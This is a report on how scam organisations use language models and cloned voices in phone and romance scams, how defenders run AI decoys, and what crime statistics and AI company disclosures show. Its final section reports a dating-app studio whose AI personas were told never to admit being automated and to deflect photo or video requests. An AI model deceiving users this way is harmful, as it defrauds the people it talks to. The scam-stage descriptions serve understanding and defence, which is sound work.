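# Language models in phone and romance scams, and the AI decoys that answer scammers

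## How phone and romance scams work, and what AI adds

In a phone scam, a caller poses as someone the victim trusts or fears, such as a bank employee, a police officer or a computer technician, and talks the victim into handing over money. Romance-baiting is slower. A stranger builds trust or affection over weeks of chat, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Both scams consist mostly of conversation, and until recently a person had to conduct all of it. Language models, which are AI systems that generate text in reply to text, can now do much of that work, and other software can speak the words in a chosen voice. Defenders have begun to use the same tools to run decoys, which are automated fake victims that keep scammers talking.

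In most of these scams the victim makes the payment. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, calls it authorised fraud when a criminal tricks account holders into sending money themselves, and unauthorised fraud when someone else moves it without their consent. Authorised fraud cost customers in Britain £576.4 million in 2025. It is hard for a bank to stop because the instruction comes from the right customer. Who bears the loss depends on the country. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement compulsory in October 2024 for many payments of up to £85,000 between British accounts. In the United States, the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023, according to a Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026).

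### A fake tech-support and bank call

*"Phantom Hacker" Scams Target Senior Citizens* (FBI, 2023) describes a scam in which the scammers use up to three false identities in turn. It can begin with a pop-up window that tells the victim to ring a number for technical help. Specialists supply that first contact. *Three Sentenced For International Multi-Million Dollar Tech Support Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes "publishers" who made pop-ups that froze the victim's screen, a broker who sold the resulting calls to call centres in India, and a man whose routing platform delivered about 15 million calls to those centres.

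The person who answers works in a call centre and follows a script. Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, collected 341 recordings in which YouTubers posed as victims. They fitted a statistical model that assumes each thing the scammer says comes from a hidden stage of the call, and estimates how likely each stage is to follow another. These stages matched those the researchers had found by reading the transcripts. The scammer first claims some authority and describes an alarming problem. Depending on the scam, the scammer then "verifies" the victim's identity or explains how to install a remote-access program, and sometimes hands over to a "supervisor" once the victim has complied. The request for payment comes late in the call. Because the YouTubers deliberately prolonged the calls, the recordings are a better guide to the script than to how real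 victims respond to it.

In the FBI's example, the supposed technician runs a fake virus scan, then asks the victim to open their bank accounts to look for unauthorised charges, so that the scammer can see which account is most worth robbing. A second scammer then rings, claims to work in that bank's fraud department, and says a foreign hacker has got in and the victim must move the money to a "safe" account. The victim may send it by bank transfer, cash or cryptocurrency, sometimes in many payments over days or months, and is told to keep the real reason secret. If the victim grows suspicious, a third scammer may pose as an official of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, or send a letter on what looks like government letterhead.

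Scam call centres divide up the work. Eurojust's *Fraudulent call centres in Ukraine rolled up* (2025) describes a network of around 100 workers, in which some made calls, some forged police and bank certificates, and some collected cash from victims. Callers who obtained money received up to 7% of it. The scammers also used remote-access software to control victims' accounts directly, which borders on unauthorised fraud.

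Criminals then move the stolen money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts often held in another person's name. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *International vishing ring dismantled in Europe* (2026) that one network of fake police and bank callers had more than 170 money mules, who moved the funds and converted them into cryptocurrency. The head of a laundering cell in San Diego helped register shell companies and open bank accounts for them, and kept a percentage of the money that passed through, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Leader of Local Money Laundering Cell Pleads Guilty* (2026).

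*Chinese National Pleads Guilty in $27 Million Multinational Fraud*, a release from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer (FDIC OIG), describes a fraud in which elderly victims sent cash by express mail to shops that accept parcels. Collectors used fake identity papers to pick up the packages. Their organiser kept 18% or more and sent the rest abroad as cryptocurrency. So the people who receive the money are often a separate group from the callers, and when a bank closes one of the receivers' accounts, the callers need another before they can collect.

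### A romance-baiting scam

Romance-baiting is also called pig butchering, a translation of the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) explains that scammers speak of fattening the pig before slaughter. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) avoid the name because it dehumanises the victims. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, 115 of whom were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. They divide the scam into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker.

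In the Hook, the first contact stage, operators send out large numbers of casual openers, such as a text to a "wrong number" or a message on a dating site. Operators are the people who talk to victims for the organisation, often under coercion. In the first few conversations they collect the target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and moves the rest to an encrypted messaging app, where the original platform's safeguards no longer apply.

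During the Line, which lasts weeks or months, the operator becomes part of the victim's daily routine. The persona is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made, and the operator gradually introduces investing as friendly advice. Once the victim trusts the persona, the operator must pass the conversation to senior staff, who carry out the Sinker. They bring the victim onto a fake trading platform that displays impressive gains, and often allow a small real withdrawal to convince the victim that it works. Then they press for larger sums. If the victim tries to take money out, they invent fees, frozen accounts or "system errors" as pretexts for demanding another payment. Finally, the platform and the profiles go offline, and launderers move the proceeds through long chains of transactions.

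*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a scammer's exchange with "Jason", a decoy the researchers presented as a 53-year-old software engineer. On day 0, a self-described Ukrainian beautician greeted him on the social network Truth Social. On day 5, she proposed moving to WhatsApp or Telegram. Morning greetings and photographs followed, then a link to an article about Bitcoin and an offer to teach him to invest. On day 12, she pushed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The researchers ended the exchange after 28 days without installing the app.

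Most of the work in such an organisation is chat. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the about 300 staff in one division in Myanmar worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13% handled the Sinker, management, laundering and the technical systems.

The two scams also pose different problems for banks. In a fake bank call, the victim means to pay a legitimate recipient but the money goes to a criminal, so checking the account holder's name or showing a warning on the payment screen can expose the mismatch. In an investment scam, the victim pays the party they meant to pay. UK Finance notes that people who trust the payee are likely to proceed despite a warning, and that the first payments are often too small to look unusual.

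### Text and cloned voices

AI can take over three jobs in these scams: writing and translating text, imitating a voice, and holding the whole conversation. Using it for writing and translation changes how a scam organisation works the least. The operator still chooses what to send, but can use a language model to turn a rough draft into fluent prose in a suitable tone, translate a message into a language the operator does not speak, or draft the next reply from the chat so far.

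A synthetic voice is any computer-generated speech. Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, based on a recorded sample. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how it works. A program called a speaker encoder converts the sample into numbers that represent how the person sounds. An acoustic model uses those numbers and new text to produce a moment-by-moment description of the sound, which a vocoder turns into audio. A few seconds of recording can be enough because the acoustic model has already learned the general patterns of speech from other recordings, so the sample only needs to supply what sets this voice apart.

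Sun and colleagues note that cloned voices tend to lose individual traits because speech models drift towards an average voice, and that accents can become irregular on rare words. They also describe voice conversion, which starts from speech instead of text, so a scammer who uses it still has to speak. The software extracts the words and pitch from one person's speech and rebuilds them in another person's voice.

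### Automating the whole conversation

A language model alone is not enough to run a chat that lasts weeks. It replies only when a message arrives, always replies at once, and can take in only a limited amount of earlier text. For their experiment, Gressel and colleagues added software that stored summaries of earlier days, delayed replies and restarted the chat after a silence. Decoys need similar support. Spokoyny and colleagues gave each of theirs a fixed biography and matching photographs because scammers ask for both.

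The equivalent on the phone is a voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation. It usually chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the other person's audio into text, a language model generates a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud, in a cloned voice if the user wants one. A separate detector has to estimate when the other person has finished speaking, because a pause may only be a breath.

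The delays of these stages add up. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, puts them at roughly 400 milliseconds for recognition, 800 for the language model and 400 for synthesis, or 1,600 in total if each stage waits for the previous one to finish. Developers shorten the wait by starting synthesis on the first sentence while the language model is still generating the rest. The delays are then 400, 300 and 200 milliseconds respectively, or 900 in total.

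The wait a listener experiences can be much longer. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played recorded lines to three voice agents that were haggling over freight prices and timed the answers from the listener's side. The median waits were 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two agents built from separate stages, and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. GPT-Live began to answer about 0.8 seconds after the caller stopped, and most of the remaining wait was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. When an agent had to consult another program, for instance to check whether a price was acceptable, the wait grew by about a second. The tests did not include the telephone network.

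People answer far faster than the agent does. Across ten languages, the most common gap between speakers is between 0 and 200 milliseconds, which implies that listeners plan their answer while the other person is still talking. A silence of two or three seconds is therefore noticeable, and the other person may start speaking again just as the agent's answer arrives. The delay probably does less damage when the agent plays a hesitant elderly customer, who can be slow without arousing suspicion, than when it plays a brisk official from the fraud department. Short fillers such as "one second" can soften the wait.

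Popoca Moran and colleagues found other weaknesses that matter for both scams and decoys. The two agents built from separate stages misrecognised about 5 or 6% of words but got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. A decoy may make similar errors when taking down a dictated account number. The same two agents also stopped talking at almost every "uh-huh", and in 5 of 30 calls the agent registered an agreement after an "ok" spoken over it.

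### Scam-baiting and its two aims

Scam-baiting means engaging a scammer while posing as a victim. People did it by hand before anyone automated it. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) describes scam-baiters who use fake personas, prepared scripts and virtual machines, simulated computers that a scammer can access without reaching the owner's real files. Many publish the encounters online, and some commentators have questioned their motives and whether what they do is legal.

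One aim of scam-baiting is to use up time that the scammer could spend on real victims. *Beyond the Prank* also reports an economic argument for this. Scammers rely on likely victims to select themselves by responding, so people who respond and never pay make that sorting less reliable. Minutes on the phone or messages exchanged are the obvious measures of success.

The other aim is to learn which accounts receive the money. If a scammer names a mule account or a cryptocurrency wallet, the people running the decoy can report it, and the bank or other institution can flag or disable it, as *Send to which account?* (2025) describes. This succeeds when the scammer discloses an account and someone acts on the information. A long conversation doesn't show that either has happened. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* divides a scam conversation into trust-building, escalation, request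 and disclosure, and account details appear only in the last stage. A decoy that rambles could therefore hold a scammer for hours and learn nothing. Agreeing to pay at once might produce an account number in a few messages, but would waste very little of the scammer's time.

If language models handled the conversation, a scam organisation could approach more people in more languages with fewer workers, and would have less to lose in a police raid. Defenders could field many more fake victims, but wasting a scammer's time does little harm once the scammer has automated the chat. Accounts for receiving money stay costly, because someone has to open each one and a bank can close it. Scammers therefore have reason to screen for decoys before they reveal an account, and defenders have reason to make their decoys convincing enough to get through. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* treats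 the scammers' mule accounts and the defenders' email identities as limited stocks that shrink as the two sides interact.

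## What crime statistics show about AI-assisted scams

Most official figures on scams depend on victims reporting them. In the United States, the FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of the total). The FBI has no comparable figures for earlier years, so nobody can tell from its count whether scammers are using AI more.

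### Where the losses fall

Investment scams accounted for about $632 million of the $893 million. The table compares AI-related losses with total losses for the types of scam most relevant to this report, with shares calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Type of complaint | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
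| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The 2% for romance scams is a poor guide to romance-baiting because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. If a victim met someone on a dating app and then lost money on a fake trading platform, the FBI may classify the complaint as investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost $7.2 billion, and the FBI's description of it closely matches romance-baiting. The 7% for investment scams is probably a better guide, although it also covers other schemes, such as investment clubs that advertise with AI-generated videos of celebrities.

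Voice cloning is best known from calls that imitate a relative in trouble. The FBI puts losses to these "distress" scams at more than $5 million. It discusses them in its chapter on AI, but does not say that every caller used a cloned voice. Even if every caller did, $5 million would be about 0.6% of the AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses the FBI counted.

People aged 60 and over lost $352 million in complaints that mentioned AI, or 39% of the AI-related total. They also lost 37% of the money in all complaints, so the figures are little evidence that scammers aim AI at older people in particular. Both percentages could be too low, because complainants do not have to give their age and about a fifth of all losses come from complaints without one.

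The breakdown by crime type is incomplete. The AI-related complaints in it add up to 13,496, about 60% of the total of 22,364, with losses of $799 million. In small categories, a few cases can also change the result substantially. Only 63 complaints about counterfeit goods and intellectual property mention AI, but they account for $10.1 million, or 38% of all losses in that category.

### What "AI related" means

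The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI, whether or not investigators have found that the scammer used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the label doesn't require confirmation.

A count of AI scams based on victims' complaints leaves out every scam in which the victim never suspected AI. When a scammer uses a language model to translate a message, the victim sees only a fluent message. The FBI writes that investment scammers often use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different from one another. Each victim sees only one of them and can't compare it with the others. A voice that sounds like a relative's is much more likely to make someone think of AI, so the complaints probably miss a larger share of AI writing and translation than of voice cloning.

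The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but the comparison does not establish it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used no AI.

The FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses would be a minimum only if every complaint that mentions AI concerned a scammer who used it, though SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade press article, calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". Some victims will have mistaken a real voice or photograph for an artificial one. Others may mention AI because the scammer claimed to be selling it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that deceptive claims about AI products have become more common, and that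 it has acted against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI could make for customers. Someone who loses savings to a fake "AI trading" platform would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if people had typed every message. The FBI does not separate such cases, and they could add substantially to the total, because between 74% and 83% of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, depending on which FBI table is used.

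Hypothetical rates show how much these two errors could change the estimate. If complaints that mention AI cover half of the money lost to scams that used it, and none of the money lost to other scams, the FBI's 4.3% would mean that scams using AI caused 8.6% of losses. If they cover only a tenth of the money lost to scams that used AI, the figure would be 43%. If they also cover 3% of the money lost to scams that did not use AI, the two figures fall to about 3% and 19%. Nothing in the complaints rules out any of these rates.

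### Evidence in a single case

A victim may not be able to tell whether a scammer used AI. Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson, crying that he has been arrested. She sends money for bail and later learns that he was at home all day. She then knows that someone impersonated him, but not whether the caller used a cloned voice. Scammers made such calls long before voice cloning was cheap, and a person sobbing on a bad line can pass for a relative, particularly if the frightened listener supplies the name.

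A recording of the call would help establish whether the scammer cloned a voice, since an analyst could look for signs of synthesis and compare the voice with that of the grandson the caller claimed to be. Police might also find voice samples and cloning software on the scammer's computer, or a company that sells synthetic speech might have a record of the words. But most people do not record their calls, and police often never find the caller, which leaves only the victim's sincere belief that the voice was exactly the grandson's. Either a good clone or a good performance by a person could produce that belief. A news story that says a scammer cloned someone's voice is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

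Video can show more signs of AI use than a phone call, which has no picture to check the voice against. The FBI describes job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements did not match the sound, or a cough could be heard but not seen. These are specific signs, although a poor connection can also put sound and picture out of step.

Unlike complaint figures, surveys also cover victims who told nobody. But respondents who report a call from an AI voice have had to guess that it was one, just as complainants do. The question's wording can push the number up further. Several respondents can report the same call if they are asked about "you or someone you know", and a question about calls received will include people who hung up and lost nothing. Security companies that sell protection against cloned voices also benefit from a high figure. Such a survey result therefore needs its exact question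 printed beside it, and even then it measures only how many people think they have heard a cloned voice.

### The losses that nobody reports

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network, a larger collection of complaints, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of this. Imposter scams, in which the scammer poses as a business, an official or someone else the victim trusts, accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026).

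Adding the FTC's $15.9 billion to the FBI's $20.9 billion would count some losses twice, because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database. According to AARP's *New FBI Report*, the FBI collects reports of internet crime, while the FTC deals with consumer scams more broadly. The FBI's total includes $3 billion that scammers took mainly from businesses by sending false payment instructions, often from hacked email accounts.

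Neither total measures scams alone. In *Consumer Protection*, testimony from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, Bagdoyan (2026) says that the US government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of what scams cost. The FBI's complaint form has no box for marking a complaint as a scam. When the auditors asked for a scam total for 2023, the FBI had to compile one, and arrived at about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion.

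Most victims of fraud do not report it to the authorities. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Using such reporting rates, the FTC estimated that fraud cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the losses they reported.

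Estimates of older people's losses show how imprecise these corrections are. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The FTC puts their real losses between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. Its range for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion (FTC, 2025). In each year, the upper figure is about eight or nine times the lower one. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's explanation that underreporting is not well understood, particularly where losses are high. A small number of very large losses make up much of the total, so if someone who loses $200,000 is more likely to report it than someone who loses $200, multiplying every reported dollar by the same factor will give far too high an answer.

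The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, multiplies all losses reported to the FBI by 7.1, which turns $20.9 billion into $148.2 billion and the $893 million of AI-related losses into $6.3 billion. The factor comes from a 2017 national survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. The group calls this the conservative choice because other studies imply a factor of 20 to 25, which would put the AI-related figure between $18 billion and $22 billion.

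Multiplying both the AI-related losses and all losses by 7.1, or by 25, leaves AI's share at 4.3%. The share would change only if victims of AI-assisted scams reported more or less often than other victims, and a 2017 survey cannot show whether they do. Multiplying also magnifies any errors in labeling complaints as AI-related. If a complaint mentions AI only because the victim bought a fake trading robot, multiplying by 7.1 counts that doubtful loss about seven times.

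### Rising losses and the spread of AI

The timing of the steep rise in total reported losses does not fit well with AI as the explanation. Losses reported to the FTC grew by nearly 430% between 2020 and 2025, which implies a starting point of about $3 billion. They passed $6 billion in 2021 and reached nearly $9 billion in 2022, so they had almost tripled by the end of 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT. They rose more slowly in 2023, to over $10 billion, then climbed to over $12 billion in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. AI could have contributed to the later growth, but scammers had already increased their takings quickly without chatbots. The FTC attributes the trend largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more.

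In Australia, by contrast, the government recorded a 13.1% fall in reported scam losses from 2022 to 2023, Bagdoyan notes, and credited a new National Anti-Scam Centre that shares information between police, companies and consumer groups. Scammers who targeted Australians had access to the same language models as those who targeted Americans. One year of data from one country cannot prove that the centre caused the fall, but it shows that losses can drop while AI tools become more widely available. British figures do not isolate AI-assisted scams either, because UK Finance sorts fraud by who made the payment, and its total for authorised fraud combines scams that used AI with scams that did not.

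Even if crime statistics correctly labeled every scam in which the scammer used AI, they would show how much people lost in those scams, not how much they lost because of AI. A scammer who drafts messages with a language model might have taken the same amount without it. Another might have used it to reach twice as many people, or to keep a victim who would have noticed clumsy English. Measuring the difference AI makes requires comparing scammers who use it with those who don't, or the same scammers before and after they adopted it. Victims can't supply that comparison because they see only the messages and calls that reach them.

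## What scam workers and AI companies report about current use

Reports from scam workers and from AI companies, which can read what scammers typed into their models, both show that scam organisations in Southeast Asia were routinely using language models by early 2025. The models mostly helped operators who still held the conversations themselves. By April 2026, at least one large dating fraud was letting a model conduct most of its chats.

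### Interviews with people from scam compounds

The most detailed testimony comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers and 30 more senior people, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts in the region, and found the victims through a Chinese support group. They interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part.

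To protect the interviewees, the researchers made no recordings and relied on notes they took during and just after each conversation. They then sorted the answers into themes, such as the chain of command in a compound or the use of translation tools. Two of them separately coded the same subset of interviews, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The two researchers therefore understood the notes in much the same way, but kappa doesn't measure whether the notes were complete or whether the interviewees were right.

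A trafficking survivor who had to chat with victims all day knows firsthand how operators use ChatGPT, but may have only heard from a supervisor what the software costs or what the technical team is building. Scammers who work willingly are probably underrepresented, because charities and survivor networks mainly know people who escaped. The study covers only compounds in Southeast Asia, so it provides little evidence about a lone scammer in Lagos or a call centre in Delhi.

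Journalists have heard similar accounts. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes the experiences of a Kenyan man named Okindo at the KK Park compound in Myanmar and of two Burmese men who used ChatGPT in other compounds. The Associated Press (AP) interviewed three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries and examined tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs. This reporting makes it unlikely that the compounds Gressel and colleagues learned about were just a few unusual ones.

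### How a compound organises its workers

Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built complexes with offices and dormitories, and others are former casinos or apartment blocks. Compound managers supply space, food and lodging to several scam companies and arrange protection from local authorities. Each company has divisions that run particular scams.

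An estimated 87% of one Myanmar division, or roughly 260 people, worked on the Hook and the Line. The estimate is based on insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims, and staffing data that the division's personnel staff confirmed. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87% as the share of labour that language models could readily automate. That is probably too high, because operators also register social media accounts and sometimes appear on video, which a model handling only the text would not replace. Other divisions may also split their staff differently.

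Operators work in small teams. One interviewee described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12. Team leaders answered questions and reported disobedient workers to a "punishment team". A worker quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (2026) was in a team of eight, with a manager above several teams and a Chinese criminal syndicate above the managers. As a reward, workers could hope for promotion to supervisor, a rank that let them come and go freely.

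New operators do not need to be skilled talkers. A Malaysian trafficking victim told the researchers that the company supplied scripts to copy and paste, and long training in how to give a target "emotional value". An operator who already pastes text can add a language model without changing much else.

Scam companies pay recruiters for workers, and the price was $5,000 for one man described in The Jakarta Post. If he stayed for a year, that would come to about $14 a day, before food, housing, guards and bribes. Companies recover some of their costs from the workers. Interviewees described inflated charges for amenities, including one for "breathing seaside air", and one family paid a $40,000 ransom to get a relative out of Myanmar. Companies also use violence to keep output up. Reuters reported that bosses at KK Park beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons.

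The other things a scam needs are cheap. An insider said a copy of a fake trading website, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site. Identity documents for setting up a social media profile cost $70 to $100.

### What operators use AI for

From the second half of 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

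The unanimous answer from the 34 is good evidence that ChatGPT use was widespread in the compounds they came from, but it does not establish that every scammer in the region used it. The 34 were not a random sample, and some may have worked in the same compound. Even in a random sample of that size, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about 8% of scam workers not using ChatGPT.

Polishing drafts, translating and drafting replies were all "routine" uses, which the researchers define as uses described by at least 75% of the 34 people. Operators asked for particular styles, such as that of an upper-class professional, and wrote to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One said that ChatGPT was much better than Google Translate because it could also change the emotional tone. Operators did all of this by copying text into ChatGPT and pasting the result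 back into the chat.

Scammers also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face. One insider belonged to a team of men who posed as soldiers. When a victim wanted a video call, they used a particular laptop with software that replaced the caller's face, so several men could play the same soldier for different victims.

The uses the researchers call "emerging" came up in fewer than 35% of the interviews, or at most 11. Some companies generated many variants of the "wrong number" greeting. Some managers shared collections of ChatGPT prompts that had worked well. A few tested having one operator use a model to answer several victims at once.

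Those trials matter more for the size of the business than the routine uses do. An operator who copies every message by hand still has to attend to each victim, so a company must find more operators to reach many more people. If a model drafts replies in many chats at once and the operator only supervises, the same staff can handle more victims. Gressel and colleagues received reports of automation in the Hook and saw it increasing in the early Line, but nobody described a model running the entire Line or a whole scam.

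### Why people still ran the conversations

Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to automating chats and that trafficked workers were still cheaper. To automate a chat, a company has to connect its software to a model through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange text. AI companies generally charge for this by the amount of text. A long romance is expensive because the model has to reprocess some of the earlier conversation before each reply.

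The study gives no prices for either side of that comparison, and most of the interviewees could not have seen the accounts. The comparison can also go out of date quickly. Gressel and colleagues note that API prices were falling, while nothing similar pushes down a company's spending on dormitories, guards and bribes. Police pressure makes holding captive workers more expensive. Even if the insiders were right in early 2025, their answer is weak evidence about the end of 2026.

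Companies also kept the Sinker for senior staff. In the study's list of themes, 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic handover, although the main text attributes the point to all of them. A clumsy message in the Sinker can waste weeks of preparation just before the victim pays, which is a bigger loss than losing a stranger in the Hook. The senior operator also has to improvise when the victim resists, and to coordinate the fake platform and the laundering. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep running this stage even if models take over the others.

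A company can automate most of its chat and still use people for the Sinker, because that stage needs so few workers. The cost argument was therefore the more important of the two, and evidence from 2026 is directly relevant to it.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can read scammers' requests, so their reports help check what the insiders remember. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users appeared to be in Cambodia and wrote mainly in Chinese. They generated public comments to post under photographs of young women, often in reply to men over 40 who worked in medicine or posted about golf. More often they used ChatGPT to translate live chats, and sometimes they supplied a persona's biography and asked for a reply in a certain voice. The insiders described the same routine uses.

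OpenAI also saw many failures. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the operator to leave them alone, and some of the public comments drew no response. Interviews about daily routine reveal less about how often fluent text fails. OpenAI could not see whether anybody paid, only that some chats mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars.

Later in the year, OpenAI banned networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI concluded in *Scam operations* (2025) that most of the networks had fitted AI into existing methods and that most requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One network invited targets into WhatsApp groups where about six apparent investors were chatting. The scammers controlled all of these accounts and had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. Other scammers asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from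 its text, probably because readers had begun to treat them as a sign of AI.

OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This compares numbers of uses, so it can't show which side benefits more, since a scammer may send one greeting to thousands of people. The estimate may also miss some uses by scammers, because a request to translate an affectionate message may not look like part of a scam.

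A network around Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, still worked in much the same way in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to translate chats, invent personas and forge passports and legal notices. They also used it to keep records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments, and to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights and meals. The advertisements suggest that the network had not automated its chats. Some of the users' conversations with ChatGPT referred to detention and escape attempts.

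Some scammers reach language models through other companies' software. *Deceptive By Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a security nonprofit that worked with AP, examines two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. KT Smart Translation covered more than 100 languages and included a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 007TG suite could manage chats on 15 platforms, generate automatic replies and pass a victim from one scammer to another. It also reported on employees' behaviour and tracked changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies, which C4ADS thinks helped bosses check whether workers were meeting quotas.

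C4ADS analysed the source code and interviewed users. The code shows which functions were available, but not how often scammers switched on the automatic replies. AP notes that the software also has legitimate uses. The suite's monitoring tool used more than 20 American, Chinese and French models, so the ban on Chinese models that Gressel and colleagues heard about did not cover every tool on the market.

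Because so many models are in use, no AI company sees all of a scam organisation's work. If scammers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, its developer sees nothing. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and have an interest in showing that they catch offenders. Their reports are strong evidence that particular scammers used a model in a particular way, but they don't reliably show how common each use is.

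### Automated conversations in 2026

Two company reports from 2026 describe more automation than the insiders did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers an operation, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human operators and automated replies continued the conversation. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. Finally, the scammers invented more fees to collect one last large payment, which they called the "kill".

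This resembles what the insiders described, with automation used mostly at the start and people taking over to get the money. But the mentors also used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages that pressed victims to pay, so AI was involved even in the stage that people controlled. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of men a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims.

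Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of automated conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were personas run by Anthropic's model Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

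That is almost 170,000 messages a day. Sending that many by hand would take about 230 people, each sending one message a minute for twelve hours a day. That is nearly as many people as worked on the Hook and the Line in the whole division in Myanmar. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

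The studio still needed people to make the apps look authentic. It recruited gig workers by invitation, mixed their profiles with the artificial ones, and paid them for messages, live video calls and following users back on social media. When they wrote messages, a smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

This fraud made money differently from romance-baiting. Users had a limited allowance of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio could earn from the conversation itself without persuading anyone to move their savings to a fake trading platform. The case shows that a criminal business can automate chat with tens of thousands of people, but not that a model can persuade a victim to make a large investment.

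It also weakens the insiders' argument about cost, since the studio evidently found it worthwhile to use a commercial model for most of its chats. But the studio may have paid less than the normal price. It bought access through resellers in China, and Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that similar services rely on stolen payment cards and credentials. Anthropic also warns that the cases it publishes are notable ones, not typical misuse.

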